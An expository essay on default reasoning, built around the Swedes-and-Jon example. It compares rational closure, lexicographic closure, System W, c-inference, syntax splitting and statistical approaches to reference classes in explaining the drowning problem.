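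Restoring a trait separately for each exceptional subgroup is still not enough, because a person may belong to more than one. Suppose the reasoner has added the rules that left-handed Swedes are normally tall, that left-handed Swedes normally speak Swedish, and that short Swedes normally speak Swedish. A Swede who is both short and left-handed breaks the first of these rules, and so is exceptional even among the exceptions. The algorithm therefore discards the general rules in one round and all three added rules in the next. No rule remains from which to conclude that this person speaks Swedish, even though the reasoner has accepted this for short Swedes and for left-handed ones. The reasoner would have to add another rule for Swedes who are both.

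Negative assertions do not avoid this problem if one keeps rational closure. By rational monotonicity, a reasoner who accepts that Swedes are normally blond, and merely denies that left-handed Swedes are, must also accept that Swedes are normally not left-handed. So the denial makes left-handers exceptional, just as the positive rule did. Applying Booth and Paris's algorithm to the two Swedish rules and this denial gives the same result, with no expectation about the hair or height of left-handed Swedes.

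Lehmann and Magidor write that adding assertions may solve almost any problem in their approach, and that useful knowledge bases will probably be very large. They left it to further research to find compact ways of describing such knowledge bases. In Jon's case, the reasoner who expects nothing can easily make the correction, as in the correction argument, but may have to make it for every trait that short Swedes share with other Swedes.

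### Small subgroups

The reasoning that made left-handers exceptional applies to any minority, as the earlier examples of j-birds and Swedes born on Tuesdays showed. Swedes are normally not from Uppsala, not cellists and not 43 years old, and a reasoner who accepted these true rules would have no expectation about the hair, height or language of Swedes in any of these groups. Thorn and colleagues count this against the whole policy of denying inheritance to exceptional subclasses.

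They consider the point especially important for conclusions about one individual, because the more we know about a person, the fewer people fit the description. If Jon were a tall 43-year-old cellist from Uppsala, nobody would hesitate to presume that he speaks Swedish, but under rational closure any one of the three rules just mentioned would remove the presumption.

The defenders' best reply begins with the earlier counting argument, which shows that a subgroup's size matters. If 95 per cent of Swedes are blond, the trait can fail only in groups that contain 10 per cent of Swedes or less. On this view, the distinction between ordinary and exceptional subclasses reflects a real difference in risk, because a group that Swedes normally do not belong to is small enough for the trait to fail there.

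The counting argument also answers the worry that no true rule would remove some mistaken inheritances. If the majority is strong, any subgroup without a blond majority is so small that "Swedes normally do not belong to this group" is true, and accepting that rule removes the inheritance. Defenders can recommend that the reasoner accept such a rule only when there is some reason to doubt that the group is typical, in which case the reasoner wants to lose the inheritance.

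This is a good defence of one way to use the method, but it does not fit Jon. People accept "Swedes are normally tall" because Swedes are tall, not because they doubt what colour hair short Swedes have. Under rational closure, accepting the rule to record that fact about height also forces the reasoner to give up everything else one would presume about short Swedes.

Some subgroups become exceptional without anyone accepting a rule about them. In the example of the Quakers, Lehmann and Magidor note that the rational closure contains "Quakers are normally not rich", because rich people are normally Republicans and Republicans are normally not pacifists. They call this conclusion debatable too. This makes rich Quakers exceptional. Having no expectation about whether they are pacifists is reasonable, since the rules conflict on that. But if the knowledge base also contained a rule that Quakers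 normally worship in silence, one would have no expectation about how rich Quakers worship either, even though no rules conflict about that.

Rational closure also does not sort subgroups by their actual size. Left-handers are a small group, but they inherit the majority's traits until someone writes this down. Short Swedes do not inherit blondness even if they are 20 per cent of Swedes and 95 per cent of Swedes are blond, which would mean that at least three quarters of short Swedes are blond. Defenders can answer that defaults carry no figures, and that a reasoner who had these figures would not need defaults. That is true, but the counting argument then supports the method only if "normally" means "with negligible exceptions" in every rule.

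### What the 1992 paper leaves open

Lehmann and Magidor do not present rational closure as the right answer everywhere. They write that the question in their title probably has "no unique answer good for everyone in every situation". They defend the more limited claims that any acceptable extension of a knowledge base must obey both System P and rational monotonicity, and that it must contain at least everything in the rational closure.

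Both theses are compatible with expecting Jon to be blond. Suppose a reasoner who has only the hair and height rules adopts the ranks in the last column of the table, where short blond Swedes have rank 1 and short dark ones rank 2. These ranks obey rational monotonicity, as any ranking does. They also preserve every conclusion of the rational closure, because they only separate people who were tied at rank 1. This breaks some ties, including the one about Jon's hair.

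So the theses do not support the claim that expecting nothing is the only sensible way to handle Jon's case. That claim depends on the correction argument, which in turn depends on the restriction to positive assertions. In 1992 Lehmann and Magidor knew of no natural construction other than rational closure that met their requirements, and they described the search for one with more inheritance as open. In 1995 Lehmann published one, lexicographic closure, under which we expect Jon to be blond.

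## The case for confining an exception to one trait

The usual complaint about rational closure concerns penguins. Suppose that birds normally fly, birds normally have wings, penguins are normally birds, and penguins normally do not fly. If all four rules were strict, there could be no penguins, because a penguin would have to both fly and not fly. The algorithm therefore discards both rules about birds and keeps both rules about penguins. The remaining rules let us conclude that a penguin is a bird and does not fly, but not that it has wings.

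Researchers call it the drowning problem when a subgroup that is exceptional in one trait loses all the traits of its larger group. Besnard and Lang, in *Possibility and necessity functions over non-classical logics*, blame a "gradual but global" treatment of conflict. It is gradual because rules have ranks, and global because a conflict at one rank removes every rule of that rank or lower, whatever the rule is about. They give the example of two witnesses to a murder. One is certain that the murderer was a blond woman and thinks, less confidently, that she wore a Chanel suit. The other is certain that she had brown hair and knows nothing about a suit. The witnesses contradict each other only about her hair, so we would still believe the remark about the suit. A global method rejects that remark too, because it rejects everything less certain than the two statements about hair.

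Jon's case has the same structure as the penguin's, with height in place of flight and blondness in place of wings. Bacchus and colleagues grant that one could defend caution about penguins on the ground that they are odd birds, but they add a case this defence does not cover. Suppose we also accept that yellow things are normally easy to see, and we hear of a yellow penguin. We have no reason to think it is an odd yellow thing, but rational closure still gives no conclusion about whether it is easy to see. Similarly, if we accept that people in yellow coats are normally easy to spot, rational closure does not let us expect to spot Jon easily in a yellow coat, because he is short for a Swede.

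They make the same complaint about zookeepers. Elephants normally like zookeepers, so we expect Clyde the elephant to like Eric the zookeeper. But once we know that Eric is unusual in some way, even one unrelated to his work, Lehmann and Magidor's rational closure no longer supports that expectation. These examples are better evidence against rational closure than the penguin's wings, because every reader already knows that penguins have wings. They also make it hard to defend rational closure as caution about odd members of a group, since Jon is not known to be odd among people in yellow coats.

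### The presumption of independence

In his 1995 paper, Lehmann set out some informal principles, with the logician David Makinson, for deciding what should follow from a set of rules. Rational monotonicity alone did not settle whether a left-handed Swede should be presumed blond or treated as exceptional. Under one of these principles, the presumption of typicality, the left-handed Swede is presumed blond unless there is a convincing reason to treat left-handers as exceptional.

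The presumption of independence goes further by letting us presume that someone known to be atypical in one trait is typical in another, "unless there is reason to the contrary". One of Lehmann's examples has the same form as Jon's case. The knowledge base contains p |~ x and p |~ not-q, and he holds that we should accept (p and q) |~ x. If p is Swedish, x is blond and q is short, this means that short Swedes are normally blond.

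The presumptions of typicality and independence can clash. Suppose that short Swedes are normally dark, and that Jon, a short Swede, owns a bicycle. The presumption of typicality extends the rule about short Swedes to those who own bicycles, so Jon is presumably dark. The presumption of independence would also let us apply the rule that Swedes are normally blond, so Jon would presumably be blond. Lehmann gives priority to typicality and concludes that Jon is presumably dark.

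Lehmann says that rational closure handles typicality and the preference for specific rules well, but does not "pay much heed to the presumption of independence". He does not derive the presumption from anything more basic, and he concedes that identifying such principles "is not cut and dried". One can therefore ask why being atypical in one trait is not itself a "reason to the contrary" about the others, and Lehmann's answer depends on what a default means.

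### Two readings of a default

Lehmann distinguishes two readings of "Swedes are normally blond". The prototypical reading, which Raymond Reiter and Giovanni Criscuolo proposed in 1983, is that typical Swedes are blond. The presumptive reading is that we should presume a Swede to be blond unless we have evidence otherwise.

The readings almost always agree when there is only one rule, but they differ when there are several. On the prototypical reading, the rules about hair and height both describe typical Swedes, who are blond and tall. Jon is short, so he is not a typical Swede, and the rules leave his hair colour open. Rational closure drops both rules in Jon's case, so Lehmann considers it the correct formalisation of this reading.

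On the presumptive reading, each rule is a separate presumption that lapses only when there is evidence against its own conclusion. Evidence that Jon is short defeats the presumption that he is tall, but not the presumption that he is blond, unless something connects height with hair color.

In Lehmann's own version of the Swedes example, p and q are each true by default, and we then learn that at least one of them is false, but not which. This is like hearing only that Jon, a Swede, is not both blond and tall. On the prototypical reading, he is not a typical Swede, so we conclude nothing more, and he may well be short and dark. On the presumptive reading, one of the two presumptions has failed, but we have no evidence that both have, so we presume that he is either short and blond or tall and dark.

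If we now learn that he is short, we conclude that he is blond. After hearing that he lacks at least one of the two traits, we did not expect him to be tall, so by rational monotonicity we keep the conclusion that he has exactly one of them. Since he is short, that trait must be blond hair.

The presumptive reading also removes the odd difference between Anna, who has no opinion about how tall Swedes are, and Karl, who knows that they are tall. Both now expect Jon to be blond, even though Karl knows that Jon is unusually short for a Swede.

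Lehmann did not withdraw the 1992 answer. He holds that rational closure is right for one reading and lexicographic closure for the other, the reading he thinks Reiter intended in his default logic. On this account, people who disagree about Jon may have understood "Swedes are normally blond" differently.

The prototypical reading supports caution only if "typical" means typical in every respect. Fernández Gil (2014), in *On the Non-Monotonic Description Logic ALC + Tmin*, studies a formal language for classes of things that has an operator for "typical members of". The language ranks individuals in a single order from more to less typical, so nobody can be more typical than someone else in one respect and less typical in another. As a result, we again cannot conclude that typical penguins have wings. Fernández Gil therefore introduces a separate order for each respect. Birds that are typical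 with respect to flight fly, and birds that are typical with respect to wings have wings. A penguin can then be untypical with respect to flight and typical with respect to wings, just as Jon can be untypical in height and typical in hair.

This repair requires someone to sort the rules by the trait each one concerns, and a mistake can block correct conclusions. If the modeller classifies "penguins do not fly" as a rule about wings instead of flight, it no longer takes precedence over "birds fly", and we can no longer conclude that a penguin does not fly.

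### Lexicographic closure

Lehmann's 1995 method formalises the presumptive reading. In this method, according to Giordano and Gliozzi, a class inherits as many of the traits of more general classes as possible, with preference for the more specific ones.

1. Rank the rules, using the same rounds as in rational closure. Rules about Swedes in general have rank 0. A rule about short Swedes has rank 1 if Swedes are normally tall.
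2. For each possible kind of person, list the rules that such a person breaks. Someone breaks a rule by fitting its "if" part and lacking the trait.
3. Count the broken rules separately at each rank.
4. To compare two kinds of person, start at the highest rank. Whichever breaks fewer rules there is more normal. If the numbers are equal, go down one rank and compare again.
5. Given a description, find the most normal kinds of person who fit it, and expect whatever they all have in common.

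The name comes from the fourth step, which resembles the ordering of words in a dictionary, where the second letters of two words matter only if their first letters are the same.

A short blond Swede breaks only the rule that Swedes are tall, while a short dark Swede also breaks the rule that Swedes are blond. Both rules have rank 0, so we compare how many each breaks and presume that Jon, who is short, is blond. System Z does not count broken rules, so it ranks the two kinds of short Swede equally.

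If we add the rule that short Swedes are normally dark, a short dark Swede breaks the two general rules, while a short blond Swede breaks the height rule and the new rule, which has rank 1. The comparison starts at rank 1, where the short dark Swede breaks no rules, so we presume that Jon is dark.

Lehmann proves that an equivalent method works with the rules themselves. We keep as many rules as are consistent with what we know, giving priority to those of higher rank, and treat the ones we keep as strict. If we know that Jon is short, we have to give up the rule about height, but we can keep the one about hair. When we reason about a penguin, we give up the rule that birds fly and keep the one about wings. If we learn that a Swede is from Uppsala or was born on a Tuesday, we give up only the trivial rule that this is not normally true of Swedes.

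The method also nearly meets the requirements that Lehmann and Magidor set in 1992. It obeys rational monotonicity, and it preserves everything in the rational closure except some conclusions that depend on useless rules, such as "dark Swedes are normally blond", which every dark Swede breaks. Given that rule, one can conclude anything about dark Swedes under rational closure, while under lexicographic closure the rule has no effect on them. Salem Benferhat and colleagues independently published a similar construction in 1993, but left the user to decide which rules had priority.

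Lehmann chose to count broken rules, whereas David Poole had compared sets of them in 1988. Suppose Swedes are normally blond, normally tall and normally coffee drinkers, and we learn that one Swede either is short and dark or does not drink coffee. We can keep the rules about hair and height, or we can keep the one about coffee. Neither set contains the other, so Poole's method treats them as equally good. Lehmann prefers to keep two rules rather than one, and so presumes that this Swede is tall and blond and does not drink coffee.

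Lehmann's reason is rational monotonicity, the principle that learning something we had no reason to doubt should not make us withdraw a presumption. Under Poole's method, we would presume that this Swede is either both blond and tall or neither. If we then learned that he is dark, which we had no reason to doubt, we would have to withdraw that presumption.

One can accept the conclusion about Jon without accepting this choice, because the conclusion does not depend on counting. A short dark Swede breaks every rule that a short blond Swede breaks, and one more. Any method that treats someone as less normal for breaking an additional rule, other things being equal, therefore leads us to presume that Jon is blond.

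Lexicographic closure ranks more specific rules higher, and a higher-ranked rule outweighs any number of lower-ranked ones. Suppose we hear that a penguin either flies or has no wings. We conclude that it neither flies nor has wings. This breaks the rules that birds fly and that birds have wings, but supposing that it flies would break the more specific rule that penguins do not fly. Lehmann notes that the maximum entropy method treats breaking the two general rules in this example as equal to breaking the specific one.

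Lexicographic closure is also harder to compute than rational closure, because it seems to require going through possibly many subsets of the rules. Lehmann calls rational closure a "quick and dirty approximation" to lexicographic closure.

### Correcting the expectation

The correction argument was that a reasoner who expects short Swedes to be blond, when only half of them are, cannot withdraw that expectation by adding a true positive rule. But the argument does not cover rules that are not about short Swedes.

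One of Lehmann's examples contains such a rule. The defaults p and q imply that, by default, p is true if and only if q is. If we add this consequence to the knowledge base as a separate rule, we can no longer conclude q on learning that p is false. For Swedes, the added rule is "Swedes are normally blond if and only if they are tall". It follows from the original two because people who are normally both blond and tall normally have both traits or neither.

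The table shows how many rules each kind of Swede breaks under the original rules, with this rule added, and with a narrower rule added instead. All the rules are about Swedes in general and have rank 0.

| Kind of Swede | Hair and height rules | Plus "blond if and only if tall" | Plus "not both short and blond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall and blond | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tall and dark | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Short and blond | 1 | 2 | 2 |
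| Short and dark | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If we add the rule "blond if and only if tall", short blond Swedes and short dark Swedes tie, and we have no expectation about Jon's hair. The rule is true in the situation that the correction argument describes. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 Swedes are blond, 800 are tall, and half of the 200 short ones are blond. Then 700 are tall and blond and 100 are short and dark, so the rule holds for 800 of the 1,000.

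But the new rule also removes the presumption that a dark Swede is tall, even if that presumption was correct. Under the two original rules, we presume this for the same reason that we presume a short Swede is blond. With the new rule, tall dark and short dark Swedes tie as well, so we can no longer presume either height. For example, the lost presumption is correct if 950 of 1,000 Swedes are tall, 800 are blond and half of the 50 short ones are blond, because 175 of the 200 dark Swedes are then tall.

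The narrower rule, "Swedes are normally not both short and blond", avoids this. It is true because short Swedes are a minority, and it follows from the rule that Swedes are normally tall. Short blond Swedes and short dark-haired Swedes now both break two rules, while tall dark-haired Swedes still break only one. So we have no expectation about Jon's hair, but we still presume that a dark-haired Swede is tall.

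This kind of correction also leaves expectations about other traits in place. Suppose we discover that only half of left-handed Swedes are blond. Under rational closure, correcting the expectation about their hair removed every other expectation about them too. Under lexicographic closure, we can add the rule that Swedes are normally not both left-handed and blond. A left-handed Swede then breaks one rule whether blond or dark, so we no longer presume either hair color. A short left-hander also breaks the rule that Swedes are tall, so we still presume that left-handed Swedes are tall.

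Lehmann's example answers the correction argument, although he presented it only to illustrate a weakness in his method. Within lexicographic closure, a reasoner who has only positive rules can represent all three discoveries about short Swedes.

### Dependence on how the rules are written

The repair works only because lexicographic closure is sensitive to redundant rules, so the same information can lead to different conclusions depending on how it is written. Under rational closure, adding or deleting a rule that follows from the others changes nothing, so "Swedes are normally not both short and blond" would have no effect.

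Lexicographic closure gives different results for the 1992 wording of the example, "Most Swedes are blond and tall", depending on whether we write it as one rule or two. If we write one rule, S |~ (B and T), a short Swede breaks it whatever his hair colour, so short blond and short dark Swedes tie and we have no expectation about Jon's hair. If we write two rules, S |~ B and S |~ T, we expect him to be blond. Yet in System P, each version can be derived from the other.

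Lehmann thinks that this sensitivity is "probably" a drawback and that any presumptive reading produces it. The sensitivity makes some sense. Someone who has accepted a single presumption that Swedes are blond and tall has to give up all of it when a Swede turns out to be short, while someone who has accepted two separate presumptions can still presume that the short Swede is blond. But few people who say that Swedes are blond and tall have decided whether they are stating one presumption or two.

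Redundant rules can also undo a correction by accident. Suppose we have added the narrower rule, so that we have no expectation about Jon's hair, and someone then adds "Swedes are normally blond or tall", which also follows from the original rules. Short dark Swedes break this new rule, so they now break three rules, while short blond Swedes still break two. We therefore again expect Jon to be blond.

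Both closures therefore depend on which true rules someone has written down. Trivial rules, such as the one about Tuesdays, can change the conclusions of rational closure, and redundant rules can change those of lexicographic closure. Redundant rules are harder to keep track of in a large knowledge base, because a rule can be redundant without anyone noticing, but they usually do less damage. The redundant rules added in these examples changed only the expectation about a trait they mentioned.

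### Penalties for breaking rules

Other methods also confine Jon's exception to his height, and some replace counting with something more flexible. Gabriele Kern-Isberner's c-representations give each rule its own whole-number penalty. Komo and Beierle (2020), in *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds*, define a situation's rank as the sum of the penalties for the rules it breaks, so a higher rank means a more surprising situation. The penalties must make every rule in the knowledge base hold, which means that for each rule, the least surprising case that fits it has a lower rank than the least surprising case that breaks it.

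For the two Swedish rules, this only requires both penalties to be at least 1. Suppose the penalty is 3 for breaking the hair rule and 5 for breaking the height rule. A short blond Swede then has rank 5 and a short dark one rank 8, so we expect Jon to be blond. Any other penalties of at least 1 would give the same result, because both kinds of short Swede break the height rule and the dark one also breaks the hair rule.

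The preference for specific rules follows from the same requirement, so nobody has to assign them priority by hand. If short Swedes are normally dark, the short dark Swede must have a lower rank than the short blond one. Both incur the height penalty, so the penalty for breaking the rule about short Swedes must be larger than the penalty for breaking the hair rule.

Many choices of penalties can satisfy the same knowledge base, and skeptical c-inference accepts only the conclusions that follow from all of them. With just the two original rules, every choice leads to the conclusion that Jon is blond. If we add "Swedes are normally blond if and only if they are tall", this is no longer true, because the answer depends on whether breaking the new rule or breaking the hair rule carries the larger penalty. Skeptical c-inference then gives no expectation about Jon's hair, so Lehmann's example works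 as a correction here too.

Lexicographic closure corresponds to one choice of penalties. Heyninck, Kern-Isberner and Meyer, in *Lexicographic Entailment, Syntax Splitting and the Drowning Problem*, describe an algorithm that finds it. All rules of the lowest rank have a penalty of 1. At each higher rank, the penalty is the previous rank's penalty multiplied by one more than the number of rules in that previous rank. With two general rules about Swedes, the penalty for breaking the rule that short Swedes are dark is 3. A short blond Swede has a total penalty of 4 and a short dark one a total of 2. The algorithm reproduces the absolute priority of specific rules because the penalty of 3 exceeds the combined penalty of the two general rules.

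### Comparing sets of broken rules

A reasoner can also do without numbers. Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl's conditional entailment gives some rules priority over others, but not every pair of rules has to be comparable. As Tan explains in *Exceptional Subclasses in Qualitative Probability*, one situation is preferable to another under this approach if, for every rule that only the first breaks, the second breaks a higher-priority rule that the first keeps. A short blond Swede breaks no rule that a short dark one keeps, so the blond case is preferable and we expect Jon to be blond.

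Tan's own proposal adds a requirement to a version of System Z in which rules can have different strengths. If two situations agree on all rules except some that one satisfies and the other breaks, the one that breaks them must have a higher rank. Tan's example, which has the same form as Jon's case, is a bird that does not fly, given that birds normally fly and normally have legs. System Z ranks flightless birds with legs and flightless birds without them equally, and the added requirement breaks the tie in favour of legs.

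Komo and Beierle's System W compares situations rank by rank, as lexicographic closure does, but by which rules they break instead of how many. At the highest rank where two situations differ, one is more normal only if the rules it breaks are a proper subset of the rules the other breaks. Short blond Swedes break only the height rule, while short dark-haired Swedes break both the height rule and the hair rule, so Jon is again presumably blond. Komo and Beierle prove that System W gives every conclusion of System Z and of skeptical c-inference, and some that neither gives. They describe it as no harder to compute than System Z.

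System W is more cautious than lexicographic closure when someone adds redundant rules. After we add that Swedes are normally not both short and blond, short blond Swedes break a rule that short dark ones keep, and vice versa. Neither set of broken rules contains the other, so we have no expectation about Jon's hair. Adding "Swedes are normally blond or tall" does not change this, because it only enlarges the set that short dark Swedes break. More rules about Swedes in general therefore cannot accidentally undo the correction. But a single redundant rule is enough to remove an expectation, and restoring it takes a more specific rule, such as "short Swedes are normally blond".

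### Independence as a formal requirement

For about thirty years, researchers explained the drowning problem mainly by example. More recent work defines it in general terms, starting from the idea that unrelated information should not affect a conclusion. In 2020 Kern-Isberner, Christoph Beierle and Gerhard Brewka proposed a requirement called syntax splitting. If the rules fall into two groups that share no vocabulary, conclusions in one group's vocabulary should depend only on that group's rules, and learning something in the other vocabulary should not change them.

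The simplest case has two rules without an "if" part, "normally a" and "normally b". This is Lehmann's version of the Swedes example with other letters. In the 2022 paper, Heyninck and colleagues note that under System Z we conclude a but withdraw it on learning that b is false, so System Z violates the requirement. They prove that lexicographic inference satisfies it. Jonas Haldimann and Christoph Beierle prove the same for System W in *Inference with System W Satisfies Syntax Splitting* (2022).

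Syntax splitting alone does not solve the drowning problem, though. Heyninck and colleagues constructed a system that satisfies syntax splitting and preserves all conclusions of rational closure, but still gives no conclusion about the penguin's wings. The rules about flight and wings both mention birds, so they share vocabulary and the requirement does not apply. For the same reason, it does not apply to "Swedes are normally blond" and "Swedes are normally tall" as we have written them.

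*Conditional Syntax Splitting for Non-monotonic Inference Operators* (Heyninck, Kern-Isberner and colleagues, 2023) extended the requirement to rules that share some vocabulary. The two Swedish rules share "Swedish", while "blond" occurs only in one and "tall" only in the other. The extension also has a safety condition, which requires that any description using the shared vocabulary and one side's own terms can be completed with the other side's terms without breaking any of the other side's rules. This holds for the Swedes, since a Swede of any height could be blond and a Swede with any hair colour could be tall.

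If the condition is met and we know everything about the shared part, learning something on one side should not change our conclusions about the other. Heyninck and colleagues call this conditional independence. We know that Jon is Swedish, which is the shared part, and his height and hair color are on different sides. Since we accept that Swedes are normally blond, we should still expect him to be blond.

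They then define the drowning problem as a violation of this requirement. A method has the problem if, for some safely split knowledge base, it concludes that members of a group normally have a trait but does not conclude this for members about whom we also know something unrelated. A method that satisfies conditional independence therefore does not have the problem, and they call the proof trivial. Their more substantial result is that lexicographic inference and System W satisfy the requirement for every safely split knowledge base, so these methods don't have to be checked one example at a time. System Z does not satisfy it. Neither does System P, according to Beierle, Spiegel and colleagues in *Conditional Syntax and Semantic Splittings of Strongly and Weakly Consistent Belief Bases*. The definition does not require the unrelated information to be surprising, so it also covers System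 P's failure to conclude that a left-handed Swede is normally blond.

The requirement also helps justify adding a rule to correct an expectation. "Swedes are normally not both short and blond" mentions both hair and height, so once it is in the knowledge base, "blond" and "tall" no longer belong to separate sides and conditional independence does not apply to them. A reasoner who discovers that short Swedes differ from others in hair colour has learned that the two traits are connected, and a rule that mentions both is a natural way to record this.

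The 2023 safety condition is very restrictive because, as Spiegel, Haldimann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Broadening the Applicability of Conditional Syntax Splitting*, it excludes any shared rule that someone could break. Suppose the rules about hair and height concern Swedes who live in Sweden, and we also accept that Swedes normally live in Sweden. This last rule uses only shared vocabulary, so it belongs to both sides. A Swede who lives in Norway breaks it whatever his hair and height, so the safety condition fails, although the rule does not connect hair with height.

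Spiegel and colleagues define a wider kind of splitting in which the two sides can share such rules. They prove that lexicographic inference, System W and skeptical c-inference satisfy the corresponding requirement. They also show that this requirement is strictly stronger than the 2023 one, since some methods satisfy only the older one. In practice, one can ignore the rules on the other side of the split when answering a question about Jon's hair, which helps most with lexicographic inference because it takes a lot of computation.

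Lexicographic closure combines rational monotonicity with inheritance by exceptional subgroups. In *c-Core closure and syntax splitting*, Wilhelm, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2026) give another method that does so. They select a single c-representation for each knowledge base by building up the penalties layer by layer, much as System Z builds its ranks. Their method obeys rational monotonicity, and because it satisfies conditional syntax splitting, it also avoids the drowning problem.

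These proofs show which methods treat traits as independent when no rule connects them. They don't show that we ought to expect Jon to be blond, because the split concerns the vocabulary of the rules, and two traits that no rule connects may still go together among actual Swedes. Heyninck and colleagues also say that drowning need not always be avoided, since it may sometimes be useful to be very cautious about assuming that someone is typical.

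## The statistical case for expecting blond hair

Lexicographic closure and related methods lead us to expect Jon to be blond because no rule connects hair colour with height. Philosophers of probability study the same step using frequencies instead of rules. They call it direct inference, or reasoning from the frequency of a trait in a group to an expectation about one member. Suppose we know that 80 per cent of Swedes are blond and 80 per cent are tall, but nobody has counted the blonds among short Swedes. How strongly should we expect Jon to be blond?

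### The narrowest class with statistics

In 1949, Hans Reichenbach gave the standard advice, which is to use the narrowest of an individual's many reference classes for which "suitable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Bacchus et al.). As Bacchus and colleagues reconstruct the advice, we should adopt the frequency in the chosen class as our degree of belief and prefer narrower classes to wider ones.

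The narrowest class containing Jon for which we have hair-color statistics is the class of Swedes, so we expect him to be blond to degree 0.8. It makes no difference that Swedes are normally tall. Jon's shortness would matter only if we had hair-color statistics for short Swedes.

It is hard to say which statistics are suitable, though. If 90 per cent of Swedes are blond and 80 per cent are tall, the limits derived earlier put the share of blonds among short Swedes between 50 and 100 per cent. If that range counts as suitable, Reichenbach's advice is to use it instead of the precise 0.9. If only 80 per cent of Swedes are blond, the range is 0 to 100 per cent, which is uninformative, so we go back to the class of all Swedes and a precise 0.8. Learning that more Swedes are blond than we thought could then make our expectation about Jon vaguer.

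Henry Kyburg, who built a theory of probability on reference classes, avoided this result. Under his rule, as *Computing Reference Classes* states it, a narrower class is better unless its range contains the range of the other class. The range for short Swedes, 50 to 100 per cent, contains 90 per cent, so we keep 0.9. Under this rule, the two majorities alone can never displace the figure for Swedes, because they always leave it possible that short Swedes are blond at the same rate as other Swedes.

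A preference for narrow classes can also be exploited with contrived classes, such as the class of all dark Swedes plus Jon. If 200 of 1,000 Swedes are dark, at most one in 201 members of this class is blond. The class is narrower than the class of Swedes, so under this preference we should be almost certain that Jon is dark. Kyburg and John Pollock both exclude classes formed with an "or" in this way. Bacchus and colleagues reply that the exclusion misses some contrived classes, as Kyburg admitted, and rules out some useful ones. Tay-Sachs disease, for example, occurs in babies from two populations, and a doctor may have only a single figure for both together.

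Reichenbach and Kyburg gave little argument for preferring narrower classes, but Thorn gives one in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*. Suppose we must state a probability of blond hair for every Swede, giving the same number to people we cannot tell apart. Our answers are scored for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which we expect the best score if we report what we believe. Thorn proves that no assignment scores better than giving each person the frequency of blond hair in the narrowest class in which we can place them.

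The ideal probability that Jon is blond is therefore the share of blonds among short Swedes, and 0.8 is a substitute for it. Under a common proper scoring rule, which penalises the squared distance from the truth, 0.8 scores better on average than 0.5 if more than 65 per cent of short Swedes are blond, and worse if fewer are.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that the choice of a class is a problem. It treats probabilities as predictions we construct with a model, and connects them with frequencies through calibration. A model that ignores height and predicts 0.8 for every Swede is calibrated, since 80 per cent of the people who get this prediction are blond. But calibration across all Swedes is little help to someone who meets only short ones. We still need a reason to think that the share of blonds among short Swedes is near 80 per cent.

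### Pollock's count of groups

*Probable Probabilities* (Pollock, 2007) offers such a reason. Pollock starts by noting that we know few probabilities. A complete set of probabilities for 300 yes-or-no statements about the world has about 10^90 entries, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. People who apply probability theory therefore assume that two traits are independent unless they see a connection. They tend to apologise for this assumption, but Pollock thinks they don't need to.

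Pollock's probabilities are nomic, meaning they concern what the laws of nature allow. The nomic probability that a Swede is blond is the proportion of blonds among all physically possible Swedes. Pollock argues that actual frequencies are not enough, because we can call a coin fair even if someone flips it once and then destroys it, which makes its actual frequency of heads either 0 or 1.

A principle called the statistical syllogism lets us apply such a probability to Jon. If Jon is a Swede and more than half of Swedes are blond, we have a reason to think that he is blond, and the larger the share, the stronger the reason. Further information about Jon undercuts this reason if it lowers the probability that he is blond. Being short makes Jon an unusual Swede, but under this principle it undercuts the inference only if short Swedes are less often blond than Swedes in general, and we have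 no information that they are.

Pollock also argues that we can estimate the share of short Swedes who are blond by counting the possible groups of short Swedes. Suppose 800 of 1,000 Swedes are blond and 200 are short. The number of possible groups of 200 has 216 digits, and only one of those groups contains no blonds. The average group contains 160 blonds, with a standard deviation of about 5, or 2.5 percentage points, so more than 99 per cent of the groups contain between 145 and 175. With 100,000 Swedes and groups of 20,000, the standard deviation falls to a quarter of a percentage point. Any share of blonds among short Swedes is possible, but nearly all the possible groups have a share close to 80 per cent.

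Pollock proves this for large populations in general. If we fix the share of Swedes who are blond and the share who are short, in nearly every arrangement the share who are both is close to the product. Here the product is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of all Swedes, or 80 per cent of the short ones. Pollock extends the result to infinite sets, such as the set of all possible Swedes, and then applies the statistical syllogism to groups. Nearly all groups of Swedes have about the same share of blonds as Swedes in general, so we have a reason to think short Swedes do too.

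An obvious objection is that short Swedes are not a random sample of Swedes, because they share a trait that may go with dark hair. Pollock reports often hearing that the argument must rely on a hidden assumption of independence or of a uniform distribution. He replies that the theorem is about proportions, which for finite sets we find by counting members, and that talk of independence or distributions makes no sense there. He asks where the gap in the argument is supposed to be.

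This reply protects the theorem, but the objection concerns the next step, from nearly all groups to this group. Pollock treats that step as open to defeat, and points out that a probability of 1 still allows infinitely many exceptions. But the statistical syllogism works only for suitable properties, which Pollock, following Nelson Goodman, calls projectible. Without this restriction, we could counter every good inference with a contrary one. Pollock admits that nobody has a good analysis of projectibility, and assumes without argument that the count of groups meets this restriction. Nearly all the groups in the count are arbitrary collections of people. Groups whose members share a bodily trait are such a tiny fraction of the total that they could differ from the rest without affecting the result.

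Thorn uses a similar count for a more modest conclusion. In one example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers, and we know nothing about how many of them serve in its command unit of ten. Among all possible groups of ten soldiers, about 4.8 per cent contain no such officer, about 18.1 per cent contain one, and so on. On average, these officers make up 25 per cent of a group, so we should expect the same share in the command unit. By the same reasoning, we should expect 80 per cent of short Swedes to be blond. This conclusion holds even if large deviations from 80 per cent are common, as long as they balance out.

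The count becomes less plausible if we use it for more than an average. When we know something about the subgroup, Thorn counts only the groups that fit what we know. If we learn that either 20 or 30 per cent of the command unit are officers, about 51.5 per cent of the fitting groups have the lower share, and the expected share is 24.85 per cent, which seems reasonable. But suppose we learn from a reliable source that either 50 or 80 per cent of the 200 short Swedes are blond. Groups of 200 with 80 per cent blond members outnumber those with 50 per cent by more than 10^26 to one. The method would therefore make us practically certain that the share is 80 per cent, though we have no evidence about short Swedes that favours it.

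### Counting whole populations

Bacchus and colleagues count whole populations instead of groups. In their random-worlds method, they fix a number of people and consider every way of distributing the traits among them. They keep the populations that fit what we know, at least approximately, and treat these as equally likely. Our degree of belief that Jon is blond is then the proportion of these populations in which he is blond or, more exactly, the limit of this proportion as the number of people grows.

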